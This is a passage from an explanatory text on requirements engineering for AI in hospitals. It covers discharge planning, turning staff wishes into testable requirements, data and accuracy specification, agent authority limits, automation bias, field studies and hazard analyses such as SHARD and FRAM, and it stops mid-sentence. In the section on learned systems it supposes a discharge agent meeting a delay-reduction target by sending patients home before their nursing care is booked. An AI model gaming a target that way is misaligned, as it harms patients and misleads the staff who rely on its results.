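# Requirements engineering for AI in hospitals: specifying and assuring decision support and care coordination

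## Requirements, hospital work and safety: the basic ideas

Requirements engineering is the part of systems and software engineering that deals with what a system must do. Its practitioners find out what people need from a system, write those needs down in a form that can be checked, and check them. Most of their methods date from a time when programmers wrote every rule a program followed. Hospitals now also use or test a different kind of software: models that learn from the records of past patients, language models that draft letters and notes, and agents, which are AI systems that carry out several steps towards a goal and can act in other computer systems. Some of this software provides clinical decision support, meaning patient-specific advice, warnings or predictions for clinicians. Some of it takes on care coordination, which means arranging a patient's care across staff, departments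 and organisations.

### One patient's discharge

Discharge planning is the part of care coordination that prepares a patient to leave hospital and arranges the care that follows. In *Optimizing Hospital Discharge Planning*, Sadel, Grant and colleagues (2026) studied it at two German university hospitals and reported that preparing one patient's plan took an average of six hours.

Suppose a 78-year-old woman who lives alone and takes a blood thinner has recovered from pneumonia and could go home on Thursday. A nurse or doctor refers her to the discharge team. In the German hospitals, the team needs her written consent before going further. Staff then read her record and talk to her or her family about the home she is returning to.

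Someone has to settle her medicines list. Project RED (Re-Engineered Discharge), an American discharge programme, has staff compare up to four versions: the ward's list, the outpatient list, the pharmacy's list and what the patient reports taking. Clinicians call this medication reconciliation. Her aftercare might then include a visiting nurse, a walking frame, follow-up appointments and a named person to read any test result that arrives after she has left. Her insurer may have to approve the cost of some of it.

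She also needs instructions she can follow. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), which publishes the programme's toolkit, distinguishes the discharge plan, which the patient takes home, from the discharge summary, which goes to the clinicians who take over her care. The plan lists each medicine with its dose and times, her allergies, her appointments for the next 30 days and the people to ring with questions. A nurse goes through it with her to make sure she understands it. Finally, a clinician signs the discharge order.

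Software could help at each of these points, either by advising a person who then does the job or by doing the job itself.

| Step | Software advises | Software acts |
|---|---|---|
| Medicines list | Flags a dose that differs between ward chart and pharmacy record | Changes the medication order |
| Aftercare | Suggests nursing services with free places | Books the service |
| Payer approval | Drafts the application for staff to send | Submits the application |
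| Instructions | Drafts plain-language text for a clinician to correct | Sends the text to the patient |
| Sign-off | Lists what is still open | Signs the discharge order |

*Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary* (Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma, 2026) sorts actions into authority tiers, according to whether an agent may take them alone, may only propose them, or may never take them. It sketches a discharge agent that is forbidden three of the five actions in the right-hand column: changing standing medication orders, sending instructions to the patient and signing the order. An Italian study that began collecting data in May 2026, *Artificial Intelligence–Mediated Discharge Document for Accessible Health Care (AIM-HEALTH)*, keeps to the middle column, with the AI drafting a simplified discharge document and clinicians validating it.

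### From a wish to a checkable requirement

The international standard for this work, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2018), defines a requirement as a statement that expresses a need together with its constraints and conditions. The need comes first, and it belongs to somebody: a patient, a pharmacist, an insurer, anyone with a stake in the system. Engineers call these people stakeholders, and they call the business of finding out what they need elicitation. What stakeholders offer at that stage is often no more than a wish. A ward pharmacist might ask for a tool that "helps keep medicines lists accurate". Nobody could test that. A requirements engineer might turn it into this:

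> For every adult inpatient on the medical wards, the tool shall show the discharging clinician each medicine that does not appear with the same dose and frequency in all three of the ward chart, the family doctor's list and the pharmacy record. The tool shall keep the discharge summary in draft until the clinician has resolved each difference.

The sentence specifies the patients, the user, the records and the kinds of difference that count, and it forbids releasing a summary while any difference is still open. A tester can load records with known differences to see whether the tool shows them all, then try to release a summary with one difference still open.

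Any such requirement assumes an intended use, which is the stated purpose, users, patients and setting for which developers build and assess a system. The MHRA, which regulates medicines and medical devices in the UK, treats a vague intended use as a potentially serious failure. Its *Crafting an intended purpose* (2023) gives the example of an eye-screening product whose manufacturer claims only that it monitors disease in patients with diabetes and alerts users when to refer them. The improved statement limits the users to optometrists trained on the software, and the patients to adults between 40 and 70 with confirmed type 2 diabetes. It narrows the task to helping identify stage 1 diabetic retinopathy, an early form of damage to the retina. It also names the compatible scanners and commits the manufacturer to a minimum accuracy. As a general test, the MHRA suggests asking whether a clinical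 trial could show that the device does what the statement claims.

Verification checks whether a team built what the specification describes, and validation checks whether the specification describes the right thing. NASA verifies a product against each "shall" statement and validates that it serves its purpose in its intended environment, with typical users and under realistic conditions. ISO/IEC/IEEE also applies both terms to the requirements themselves. Before anyone builds anything, engineers can verify that the requirements are well formed and validate that they match what stakeholders intended.

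The medicines requirement above could pass verification and fail validation. Suppose the woman with pneumonia buys ibuprofen at the supermarket for her knees. Ibuprofen makes bleeding more likely when taken with a blood thinner, but it appears in none of the three records. The tool works as specified and finds no difference, so the summary goes out. Asking the patient, the fourth source in Project RED's procedure, might well have revealed the ibuprofen.

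A formula from the computer scientists Zave and Jackson, which Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *From Failure to Alignment*, apply to machine learning, helps to locate the fault:

D, S ⊨ R

Here R is what stakeholders want to be true in the world, in this case that she goes home on a safe combination of medicines. S is what the machine must do, which is to compare three records and show the differences. D is what the engineers assume about the world, in this case that every medicine she takes is in at least one record and that a clinician who sees a difference will deal with it properly. The symbol ⊨ means that D and S together guarantee R. In the ibuprofen case the tool meets S, but D is false, so R is not guaranteed.

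### Why learned systems are harder to specify

When the rules are written by hand, S is at least a text that people can read. A drug-interaction checker contains a line that triggers a warning for ibuprofen with a blood thinner, and a pharmacist can read that line and object to it. A learned model has no such line, because its behaviour comes from training on data and a target that developers choose. The data therefore become part of what engineers have to specify. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026), a paper on the software development life cycle (SDLC), lists the data's sources, access rights, volume, meaning, freshness and quality among the things to specify. In the eye-screening example, the age limits and the exclusion of type 1 diabetes came directly from the training data, which covered only people with type 2 diabetes aged 40 to 70.

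Accuracy is also expressed as rates. Sensitivity is the share of people with a disease whom a test flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the test does not flag. In the eye-screening statement, these are at least 97% and 88% respectively. If 1,000 people are screened and 100 have the disease, the software gives 97 correct alarms, 3 missed cases and 108 false alarms at those rates. If only 20 of the 1,000 have the disease, the same software gives about 19 correct alarms and 118 false ones, so the share of alarms that are correct falls from nearly one in two to roughly one in seven. Moving the cut-off to reduce false alarms would mean missing more disease, and engineers cannot settle that trade-off on technical grounds. Delegates at a February 2026 workshop, summarised in MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop*, pointed out that an error rate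 that looks low before a product goes on sale can still put many patients at risk once hospitals use it widely.

A model's error rate can change when its setting changes. *Causal Models in Requirement Specifications for Machine Learning* (2025) explains that models learn correlations, so their performance can deviate drastically outside the training context. Medical practice can also change after a model is trained. Habli, Lawton and Porter (2020), in *Artificial intelligence in health care*, give the example of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors have been moving away from giving fluids and towards vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, so a model trained on older records learned an older way of treating patients. Introducing the model may change practice again, which can invalidate the assumptions behind its safety assessment.

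A model can also meet its specification and still fail, because its developers specified the wrong thing or too little. Habli and colleagues discuss AI Clinician, a research system from Imperial College London that uses 48 features of a patient's record to recommend doses of fluid and vasopressor for each four-hour window. Its developers trained it to avoid deaths. But the electronic record cannot capture all the fluid a patient loses, and the system could recommend more fluid even when a doctor at the bedside can see that the patient already has too much. Habli and colleagues conclude that no specification can cover everything clinicians intend such a system to do.

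A similar problem arises with discharge. Arora and colleagues suggest using a measurable threshold to decide whether an agent is worth its complexity, such as cutting discharge delays by at least 20% over 90 patient episodes. An agent could meet that threshold by getting patients home before anyone had booked the nurse they needed. In their fuller example, they pair delay with the rate of medication reconciliation errors. This is better, but it would still miss a patient who came back a week later because nobody had arranged her care.

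### What agents add

A model that only recommends has no effect until a person acts on its advice, but an agent may act without one. In the discharge system that Arora and colleagues sketch, a coordinating program divides the work among three agents. One reconciles medicines from the health record and pharmacy data, another deals with insurers' portals and booking systems, and the third drafts the patient's instructions. Staff can catch a wrong suggestion before acting on it, but by the time they notice an agent's mistake, a wrong booking has already taken a slot or a wrong application has already reached the insurer.

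So the requirements have to cover what the agent may do, in which systems, on whose authority, and when it must stop. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run on large language models, adds that they should also cover what evidence the agent must keep and when a person should intervene. If the insurer's portal goes down on Wednesday afternoon, the agent has to signal that the case needs a person's decision (escalation) and return the half-finished application to a member of staff with the information needed to complete it (hand-back).

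Software that only gives advice can still be unsafe. Habli and colleagues observe that clinicians gain little from the software if they work out an independent view of every recommendation. But if they accept its recommendations blindly, they provide no check on it. The tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking is called automation bias. Engineers therefore have to assure the software and the clinician together, and specify oversight (a person's ability and duty to check, correct or stop what the system does) as carefully as the software.

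### Hazard, harm and risk

Harm is injury to a patient, such as the woman with pneumonia bleeding into her stomach after she goes home. A hazard is a state of the system that could lead to harm. A discharge list that omits her ibuprofen is a hazard even if she never bleeds. Risk combines the likelihood of the harm with its severity. Engineers keep these terms separate because they cannot test a tool against "the patient shall not bleed", but they can write a safety requirement to prevent a hazard or limit its harm. For example, they might require the tool to keep the summary in draft until a clinician has recorded asking the patient what else she takes.

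A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Habli and colleagues value safety cases partly because writing one exposes hidden assumptions, which other people can then challenge.

### Kinds of evidence

Research on requirements for AI developed mostly outside hospitals. In *Requirements Engineering for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Ahmad, Abdelrazek and colleagues (2022) found 43 studies from 2010 to mid-2021. Thirteen had no empirical part, and most of the empirical work concerned self-driving vehicles and the management of data requirements. Evidence for hospitals therefore has to come from several kinds of research that address different questions.

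Field studies record what staff do and what they want. Sadel and colleagues held workshops with 33 discharge staff, 23 of whom also filled in a questionnaire, and interviewed five doctors and nurses. Such studies can reveal needs that engineers would not have guessed, but they cannot show that a tool would meet those needs, because nobody has tried one. Hazard analyses trace possible harms back to their causes, which yields safety requirements but gives little idea of how often the harms occur.

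A design proposal can show that an idea is coherent. Arora and colleagues consulted two senior practitioners about their proposal and name testing on real systems as the next step. A prototype shows that a system can be built, but a demonstration on invented or past cases does not show how well it would work on a busy ward. Experiments provide the strongest evidence about causes. Researchers can plant errors in an AI's advice and count how many clinicians catch them under different conditions, although the setting is artificial and no real patient is waiting.

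Worked safety cases show whether developers can build a convincing argument and where they lack evidence. A safety case is still an argument, often made by the people who built the system, and it needs support from outcomes in real care. Some of those outcomes appear in records of use, such as logs, incident reports and counts of how often staff override an alert. These records show what happened at real scale but often not why, since a ward that adopts a tool early may differ in other ways from one that does not. Audits check whether conduct meets a duty, for instance whether a hospital holds the safety documents that a standard requires. A hospital can pass such an audit with a poor document, or fail it with a system that harms nobody.

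## Field studies with clinicians and discharge staff

Requirements engineers usually begin with the people who do the work, because official procedures often describe it poorly. When Sadel and colleagues asked discharge staff at two German university hospitals how they plan a discharge, one said that there was a written process but that practice deviated from it quite a lot. Staff passed on much of the procedure by word of mouth. Developers who relied on the written process would have built a tool that didn't match how staff plan discharges.

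Each hospital has about 1,300 beds. Fourteen discharge staff took part in workshops at the first hospital in July and August 2023, and 19 at the second in July 2024. The researchers asked them what they understood by AI, discussed what it might do for them, and had them map the current discharge process and an ideal one. The five interviews with doctors and nurses were all with people from one researcher's professional network at the first hospital.

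### Seven steps, and where they go wrong

No single sequence of steps applied in every department, so staff and researchers agreed to describe a best case:

1. A nurse or doctor refers the patient to the discharge team, and the patient consents.
2. Discharge staff assess what care she will need.
3. They advise the patient and her family on the options, and offer crisis counselling if necessary.
4. They collect further information from the patient and the ward, including her treatment needs and the likely discharge date.
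5. They write an individual plan.
6. They put the plan into effect by applying to insurers, contacting care providers and ordering equipment.
7. They confirm the arrangements with everyone involved and brief the patient and her family.

The process often goes wrong at the first step. A national nursing standard calls for an initial assessment within 24 hours, but one participant said the team was relieved to get a referral at all, because too often the ward remembered to send one only on the day before discharge. Missing or wrong details cause problems in later steps. Staff sometimes have to search for a relative's phone number, and one described calling a listed relative who turned out to be the patient's ex-partner.

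Sadel and colleagues group the factors that affect success into seven categories: staffing, complete and timely information, differences between departments, deadlines, documentation and consent, changes in the patient's needs, and the supply of aftercare places. Some departments start planning early, while others, such as surgical oncology, start only after the patient has left. Staff who are short of time may enter placeholders such as "1234" in the software and look for the real data later.

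In the questionnaire, eight of 22 respondents said they spent more than half their working time documenting aftercare needs, and five of 23 said the same of coordinating with colleagues. Sadel and colleagues write that most respondents spent over half their time on documentation and coordination. That may be true of the two tasks combined, but the published counts cannot confirm it because they cover each task separately and in broad bands.

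Staff ratings of the discharge planning process come from only eight people, all at the first hospital. All eight said they often had too little time, and none thought the process usually ran smoothly. Six said that communication with doctors and nurses did not work well, and six said they received discharge notifications too late. Percentages make these answers look stronger than they are, since each person counts for 12.5 points. The average of six hours per plan also calls for some caution, because the researchers did not time anyone and the figure appears to rest on what staff told them.

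### What staff asked for

The researchers sorted the staff's wishes into four groups of core requirements.

| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
| Communication and notification | Alerts about transfers, deaths and changes to surgery; reminders about missing test results and cost approvals; sorting of phone calls by topic |
| Discharge and aftercare planning | Early signs that a patient will need care; a search for nursing services and homes with free places; warnings about duplicate registrations |
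| Data management and documentation | A check that data are complete before planning starts; forms with known details already filled in; plausibility checks on discharge reports |
| Needs assessment and responsibilities | Suggestions for medical aids; flags for homelessness, addiction or hearing loss; assignment of each case to the right team |

Much of this does not need AI. Sadel and colleagues point out that a simple rule can send an alert when a patient changes ward. The difficulty is that the hospitals' separate programs for nursing records, billing and aftercare rarely exchange data well. The researchers see more of a role for AI in judging which alerts are urgent, deciding who should receive them, and matching information across systems. An engineer would therefore do well to write "the system shall notify the planner" and choose the technology later.

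Staff suggested that software might go beyond advice by contacting insurers, or by creating clinical orders when the record contains the necessary information and a clear medical reason. The project's final report, *Interaktive KI-Assistenz zur prädiktiven und flexiblen Steuerung im Entlass- und Überleitungsmanagement (KIAFlex)* (Kunze, Ettl and Bejan, 2026), concludes that staff mainly wanted support and relief, and did not want to automate complex decisions completely. These findings could be compatible, since someone may accept software ordering a walking frame but not choosing a nursing home. A list of features does not settle which actions need a person's approval, so engineers have to go back to staff and ask about each one.

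### Turning a wish into a requirement

Staff considered an automatic alert particularly important when a patient's Barthel Index changes. The index is a score, usually from 0 to 100, for how well someone manages everyday activities such as eating, washing and walking. A drop in the score may mean a patient who was going home alone now needs a nurse every morning.

"Tell us when the Barthel Index changes" leaves a good deal open. The system needs a trigger, a recipient and a time limit. An engineer might propose this:

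> When anyone saves a Barthel Index for an inpatient with an open discharge referral, and the score differs by 10 points or more from the score used in the current discharge plan, the system shall notify the assigned discharge planner within 15 minutes. The notice shall show both scores and the planned discharge date. If the planner does not acknowledge the notice within two working hours, the system shall notify the planner on duty.

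The numbers are illustrative, and discharge staff would have to settle them. A tester can then check the requirement with invented patients.

| What the tester does | What should happen |
|---|---|
| Saves a score of 70 for a patient whose plan uses 85 | The planner receives a notice within 15 minutes |
| Saves a score of 80 for the same kind of patient | No notice |
| Saves 80 one day and 75 the next | A notice after the second score |
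| Saves 70 for a patient without a discharge referral | No notice |
| Leaves a notice unacknowledged for two working hours | The planner on duty receives it |

The requirement is for the system to compare each new score with the one in the plan. If the system compared it with the previous score, a patient could lose five points a day for a week without setting off an alert. The test with two small drops in score checks for this problem.

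A system could pass all five tests and still be useless. Suppose nurses on the pneumonia patient's ward score her on admission and never again. Her condition gets worse, but the score in the record stays at 85, so the system correctly sends nothing. The alert works only if somebody reassesses her. If observation on the ward shows that staff seldom do, the hospital needs a rule about when to repeat the score, or the engineers need a different trigger.

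### When a requested feature is a hazard

Staff also suggested restricting access to the patient record until the Barthel Index score is entered. Discharge staff lose time chasing incomplete information, and a locked record would give people a strong reason to enter the score.

But if the restriction applies to the doctor on call, it creates the hazard that a clinician treating a patient cannot read her record. The woman with pneumonia could fall and hit her head on her first night, before anyone has scored her. The doctor would open her record to check whether she takes a blood thinner, which would make bleeding in the skull more likely, and the system would refuse access. A feature intended to improve her discharge plan would then delay her emergency treatment.

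A less dramatic danger is that a nurse who needs the record quickly may type in a made-up number, much as staff already type "1234". If the nurse enters 100, the system opens the record and the discharge planner sees a patient who apparently needs no help at home. The alert described above would then measure changes from that invented score. Staff also asked for software to generate the Barthel Index automatically. Combined with the restriction, this could open the record using a score that no one had checked at the bedside.

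The need behind the request is still a good one, and engineers can meet it without locking anything:

> The system shall not restrict a clinician's access to a patient's record because a Barthel Index is missing. When a discharge referral is open and no score exists, the system shall show "not yet assessed" to discharge staff and add the assessment to the ward nurse's task list.

Testers can delete the score from a test record, then check that every clinical role can still open the record and that the new task appears. If the hospital wants a stricter control, it could hold back the request to the nursing service until someone has entered a score, with an override for urgent cases. At worst, this would delay a request, which is much less serious than making a record unreadable.

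The completeness check on the staff's list raises a similar problem. If software blocks discharge planning until all the data are present, one missing phone number could hold up a referral that was already late. Participants can easily miss these risks in a workshop about what would make work easier, and systematic hazard analysis is designed to look for them.

### Tracing a need to a test

A much larger exercise shows how engineers keep track of hundreds of needs. *Integrating Participatory Social Innovation Into Requirements Engineering for AI Health Care Solutions* (Dantas, Cabrita and colleagues, 2026) describes RadioVal, a European project evaluating an AI tool that uses MRI scans to predict how a breast tumour will respond to chemotherapy given before surgery.

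The project consulted 148 people. Twenty-three health professionals answered a survey, 16 patients and carers joined focus groups, and six people gave long interviews. The other 103 took part in three rounds of workshops. Participants held an open discussion in the first round, concentrated on ideas for the tool in the second, and examined a prototype in the third. The team also took requirements from its funding contract and from medical device law and other regulations. It began with 218 requirements and accepted 184 after merging duplicates and rejecting some as infeasible or out of scope. Of these 184, 125 came from stakeholders, 44 from the contract and 15 from regulation.

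The team gave each requirement an identifier and recorded its source, rationale, author, priority and history. Whoever interprets workshop comments may misunderstand them, and a record of the source lets a colleague check the notes and object that the doctors meant something else. Dantas and colleagues report that 116 requirements changed significantly in content or priority after the stakeholder workshops.

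The next stage is to derive solution requirements, which are concrete statements about the product. One stakeholder requirement in the project is that patients want to know at all times which treatment options they have. For example, an engineer might derive from this that the results page shall list every treatment option the clinician has recorded for the patient. The engineer stores the identifier of the patients' requirement next to the new requirement, so that anyone can follow the link in either direction.

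To verify the solution requirement, a tester records three options and checks that all three appear. To validate it, the team shows the page to patients and asks them to explain their options. Tracing the requirement back to the original need also exposes a gap, because the patients said "at all times" and only the clinician can open the page. The tester would miss this problem because the page meets the solution requirement, which was derived incorrectly from the need.

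Verification methods depend on the requirement. Dantas and colleagues suggest that a person can check that every page of a website has a logout button by clicking through it, but that testing a requirement to handle 100 login attempts a minute needs software that simulates the users. The project team wrote 80 solution requirements. They could not link every original requirement to one of these, partly because they were also producing policy recommendations and other outputs. They reviewed the unlinked requirements periodically and described progress on them in words.

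### Who decides what matters

RadioVal prioritised its 184 requirements using MoSCoW, which sorts requirements into "must have", "should have", "could have" and "will not have". Five experts classified each requirement, and the team converted their answers into scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1. Requirements with an average of at least 1.5 became "must have", and those with an average from 0.5 to 1.4 became "should have".

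The experts agreed completely on 76 of the 184 requirements. They disagreed most about preventing the algorithm's predictions from being biased between patients of different races. Three experts called this a "must have" because such bias is wrong. Two called it a "could have" because the available training data contained too little information about race to make it achievable. Under the project's scoring rule, those votes average 1.2:

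(2 + 2 + 2 + 0 + 0) / 5 = 1.2

The result is a "should have", which none of the five experts had chosen. They were answering two different questions, one about importance and the other about feasibility, and the average hides this. Lowering the priority does not make the bias less harmful or provide the missing data. It would be better to record the requirement as essential and currently untestable, then decide whether to collect the data, restrict the tool's intended use or not use the tool. Averaging MoSCoW ratings is a poor way to decide whether to control a hazard, though MoSCoW is reasonable for choosing between convenience features.

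The choice of voters also matters. Forty of the 148 participants were patients or carers, but patients did not take part directly in setting priorities. Dantas and colleagues explain that the technical wording could have made it hard for them to contribute, so an expert who had worked on the earlier consultations helped represent their views. A Polish organisation of young cancer patients asked for information about further treatment and possible clinical trials, but this became a "will not have" because the project lacked the resources. Of the 44 contract requirements, 38 became "must haves", compared with 40 of the 125 from stakeholders. Some of that difference is to be expected, since the project had promised its funder certain results, but it means that the people consulted had only limited control over what the team would build.

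Dantas and colleagues acknowledge that they demonstrate a workable process but do not measure its effect on clinical care. Nobody compared the resulting tool with one that developers specified on their own.

### Disagreement between experts

Expert interviews can reveal such conflicts before a vote obscures them. For *Improving AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems and Their Integration Into Care*, Giebel, Raszke and colleagues (2025) interviewed 17 German experts in the summer of 2023. The experts included developers, representatives of doctors, carers, patients and insurers, and specialists in law, ethics and regulation. The researchers collected 227 statements on improving clinical decision support and sorted them into six categories: technology, data, users, studies, law and general matters.

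The experts disagreed most sharply about oversight. Some wanted doctors to question every recommendation, as they would an unusual laboratory result. Others wanted users to trust AI more, and expected that doctors would eventually follow some recommendations without checking them, once validation had made the system reliable enough. Giebel and colleagues warn that if doctors had to check every recommendation, they might reject the tool because it would save them little work. They also warn that while teaching staff about the benefits of AI may encourage them to use it, it may also encourage them to trust it blindly.

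The experts also disagreed about local adaptation. A developer described Germany's acute hospitals as 1,200 separate ecosystems and wanted to set up a project in each one, while a doctors' representative wanted standard systems that work across locations. An engineer who interviewed only one of them would have recorded a clear requirement without learning that it was disputed.

Giebel and colleagues suggest countering automation bias by showing the system's advice only after clinicians have entered their own assessment, but they note that users might enter "dummy inputs" to get to the advice. The discharge staff's "1234" suggests this worry is realistic. Another idea from the interviews was to occasionally show deliberately incorrect advice to test whether users are paying attention. That would need strict safeguards in real care, because a clinician might act on the incorrect advice.

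A developer also recommended running a new system in the background for about six months while the hospital compares the system's decisions with those of doctors. This recommendation is easier to turn into a requirement because the hospital can specify how long the trial lasts and how much disagreement it will accept.

### The data that staff said they needed

Published guidance often gives practitioners a limited role. In *Healthcare practitioner involvement in data-driven clinical decision support development and evaluation*, Evans, Bryant and colleagues (2026) reviewed 32 frameworks for developing, evaluating or reporting on such tools. Nine made no recommendations about practitioners. The others mostly treated them as users whose training or satisfaction developers should consider. A minority treated them as experts who could help shape the model, but none of the formal reporting guidelines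 did. Those guidelines cover what to include in a publication, though Evans and colleagues suspect that developers also use them as instructions for doing the work.

None of the 32 frameworks recommended involving practitioners in preparing the data or monitoring a product after release. The review covers only guidance in English and excludes frameworks for particular specialties. Some developers no doubt do more than the guidance recommends, but the omission is still serious, as the German discharge project shows.

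The German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, one of the project's partners, tried to predict which patients would need aftercare. Zeyen, Grüger and Bergmann (2026) report in *Abschlussbericht Teil II* that they first asked the hospitals' social services which information mattered. Staff named, among other things, the patient's living situation, nursing history, Barthel Index and own resources for care. The hospitals supplied records from 2019 to 2023, but the initial dataset lacked those four items.

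As a result, on the day of admission the models found only 54% of the patients who later received aftercare. With all the information available by the day of discharge, they still found only 61%. About 18% of the test patients had an aftercare need on record. In a group of 1,000 such patients, the models would have found about 97 of the 180 with a recorded need on admission and missed 83. Zeyen and colleagues also found large groups of patients with identical data, only some of whom had received aftercare, so no model could have told them apart using that data. They attributed these differences to unrecorded or wrongly requested aftercare, patients' own wishes and circumstances at home.

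The results were much better for older patients who had moved to the orthopaedic department. The best model found 95% of those with a need, and adding nursing histories raised this to 97%, but the hospital had usable histories for only 243 patients. Most of the improvement over the general model came before the histories were added, in a group where roughly half the patients received aftercare anyway. Without the histories, about a third of the patients the model flagged had no recorded need.

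Zeyen and colleagues judged the predictions too weak for a trial with discharge staff. Data protection issues had already delayed the project, and Kunze and colleagues report that the project never piloted the complete system and tested only a chatbot, with five discharge staff. The staff had been right about the information they needed, but the project could not obtain enough of it. If the developers had treated those items as data requirements and checked that they were available before choosing a model, they could have seen the problem earlier.

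### What elicitation can miss

People cannot always describe their own work. *Requirements Elicitation and Modelling of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Ahmad, Abdelrazek and colleagues, 2023) discusses knowledge that stakeholders have but never mention, often because it seems too obvious. Other requirements are unknown to everyone at the start. In the paper's case study of a phone app that reminds people with diabetes to stand up, the developers discovered only later that the model could not set goals for users, so users had to enter them by hand.

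Observation can reveal some of what people leave out. *IT-supported Hospital Discharge Management* derived 37 requirements, in 14 groups, from interviews, published studies, legislation and shadowing, in which a researcher follows people as they work. Sadel and colleagues relied on what staff reported. They could learn that people enter "1234", but not how often, in which fields, or whether anyone corrects it, all of which an engineer designing a mandatory field would want to know.

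Small samples are less of a problem for discovering needs than for measuring them. One discharge worker's story about ringing an ex-partner is enough to show that contact details can be wrong, but not how often they are. A sample of 33 staff from two large university hospitals also cannot represent a small district hospital with one social worker.

The lack of patients is a more serious omission. Sadel and colleagues say they aimed to include the perspectives of patients and relatives, but all their participants were professionals. Kunze and colleagues later surveyed patients and relatives in Mannheim and Freiburg and found moderate to high acceptance of chatbots, especially as an addition to personal advice. The finding is useful, but a survey about chatbots does not show what patients want from the whole discharge process.

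Staff, for example, suggested that AI could email updates to patients and their families. In interviews in *Patient expectations for artificial intelligence transparency and agency* (2026), patients were most concerned about knowing how AI is involved in their care and keeping control over their own health. A patient with those concerns might want to decide who receives the emails. If her listed relative is an ex-partner, automatic updates could disclose her medical details to someone she no longer trusts. A workshop with patients might well have produced a requirement to confirm the recipients with the patient before any email is sent.

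The workshops also took place in 2023 and 2024, when few participants are likely to have used an AI agent at work. People can describe their current problems in detail, but they have to guess what supervising software that acts by itself would be like. In *Healthcare Professionals' Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work* (2026), health professionals expected agents to take over some routine administration and to create new work in supervising them, checking what they had done and handling exceptions. The discharge staff's list contains hardly anything about that work. They asked for a log of the documents the hospital had issued, but not for a way to withdraw an insurance application that an agent had left half finished.

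## Hazard analyses that turn possible harms into requirements

Hazard analysis is a way to look for problems that nobody has encountered yet, unlike those the discharge staff described in the German workshops. Analysts go through a description of a system piece by piece, asking a fixed set of questions, and write a safety requirement wherever an answer points to possible harm.

The main methods differ in what analysts describe. In guideword analysis, they describe the information that flows through a design; in the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), the work that staff do; and in System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), who or what controls each part of the system.

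### Guidewords: HAZOP and SHARD

Engineers developed the Hazard and Operability Study (HAZOP) in the 1960s. A team applies words such as "more", "less" and "reverse" to each part of a design. In a chemical plant, "reverse" might prompt someone to ask what happens if liquid flows back up a pipe.

Software Hazard Analysis and Resolution in Design (SHARD) adapts this to flows of information. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) lists SHARD's five guidewords as omission, commission, early, late and value. For each guideword, analysts write down what could go wrong, what might cause it, what effect it would have, and what in the design would detect or prevent it. If the protection is too weak, they recommend a change.

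This example covers only the flow of data from the pharmacy record to the tool that compares three medicines lists before discharge.

| Guideword | What goes wrong | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | The pharmacy record never arrives | The tool compares the other two lists and shows no difference |
| Commission | The tool receives a record for another patient with the same surname | The clinician sees medicines the patient does not take |
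| Early | The record arrives before the pharmacist enters that afternoon's change | The tool compares an old dose |
| Late | The record arrives after the summary has gone out | Nobody sees the difference in time |
| Value | The record shows 5 mg instead of 0.5 mg | The clinician may replace the right dose with the wrong one |

The omission row leads to a safety requirement that the tool shall not display "no differences" unless it has received all three records. A tester can check this by disconnecting the pharmacy system and seeing what the tool displays.

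Stefanakos and colleagues studied the hazards of MammoBot, a prototype with two robotic arms that support a patient during a breast X-ray. It is meant for women who lack the upper-body strength to hold the position themselves and whom radiographers cannot hold while the X-ray machine is on. The team mapped the procedure with radiographers, radiologists, roboticists and representatives of a spinal injuries charity. They then used SHARD to look for technical and procedural deviations, and STPA to look for unsafe interactions with users.

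Many of the hazards identified came from bad timing, premature actions and people misreading what the robot was doing, even when no component had failed. One plausible example comes from applying the guideword "early" to the end of a session, when the robot's arms relax. If they relax before staff have hold of the patient, she could fall. An engineer might therefore require the arms to stay firm until the radiographer confirms that someone is supporting her.

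SHARD works best while a system is still being designed, but Stefanakos and colleagues warn that the analysis loses much of its value if the finished system differs from the design. They also note that the analysis depends on how imaginatively the analysts apply the guidewords.

### Everyday work: FRAM

FRAM deals with the gap that the German discharge staff described between written procedure and practice. Its users call the official version work as imagined and the real one work as done. An analysis has five steps:

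1. List the functions, which are the things that people and machines do, such as prescribing a drug or checking a dose.
2. Describe each function by its input, output, preconditions, resources, timing and controls.
3. Link the functions. A signed prescription, for example, is the output of prescribing and a precondition for giving the drug.
4. Record how each function varies in practice, and why.
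5. Trace how the variations affect one another.

The "resonance" in FRAM's name refers to small variations that combine to produce a large effect. For example, a busy doctor might give an order aloud, and a busy nurse might check the dose only quickly. Either might be harmless alone, but together they could let a misheard dose reach the patient. FRAM's users also hold that success and failure have the same source, because the flexibility that gets an urgent drug to a patient in time can also let a mistake through.

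The SAM project used FRAM to prepare for autonomous infusion pumps, which would manage the flow of drugs into a patient's vein. Furniss, Nelson and colleagues (2020), in *Using FRAM to explore sources of performance variability in intravenous infusion administration*, studied a 20-bed intensive care unit at an English teaching hospital. The unit used paper prescription charts and "smart" pumps with built-in dose limits. It usually had one nurse per patient, and the sickest patients could be on 10 to 20 infusions at once.

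Clinicians, safety engineers and specialists in IT and human factors met about once a month from September 2018 to May 2019. They also walked through the process on the unit twice. Their model has 38 functions and shows several differences between the ideal procedure and actual practice.

| Work as imagined | Work as done |
|---|---|
| A doctor writes a full prescription before a nurse gives the drug | In an emergency the doctor may give a verbal order. A nurse may also continue an infusion that is running out before a doctor has reordered it |
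| Two nurses check the infusion before it starts | The check may be brief, may come after the infusion has started, or may not happen |
| Nurses use a vein access point in good condition | They may use a poor one if delaying an urgent drug would be worse |
| Drugs run at the normal speed | A nurse may run one faster to make room for another |

Nurses have reasons for these departures. For example, the unit's rules forbid a nurse to leave her patient, but she has to leave to check a colleague's infusion. Furniss and colleagues chose not to judge whether each variation was good or bad, and to leave out ordinary failures such as picking up the wrong drug. Their study therefore describes in detail where the work is under strain, but it doesn't list every hazard.

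It does help engineers to see what could go wrong with an autonomous pump. A pump that refused to start without a written prescription would enforce the official procedure, but it would also delay treatment in an emergency, much like the locked patient record. A pump that accepted any instruction would remove the protection that a prescription gives. An engineer might propose something between the two:

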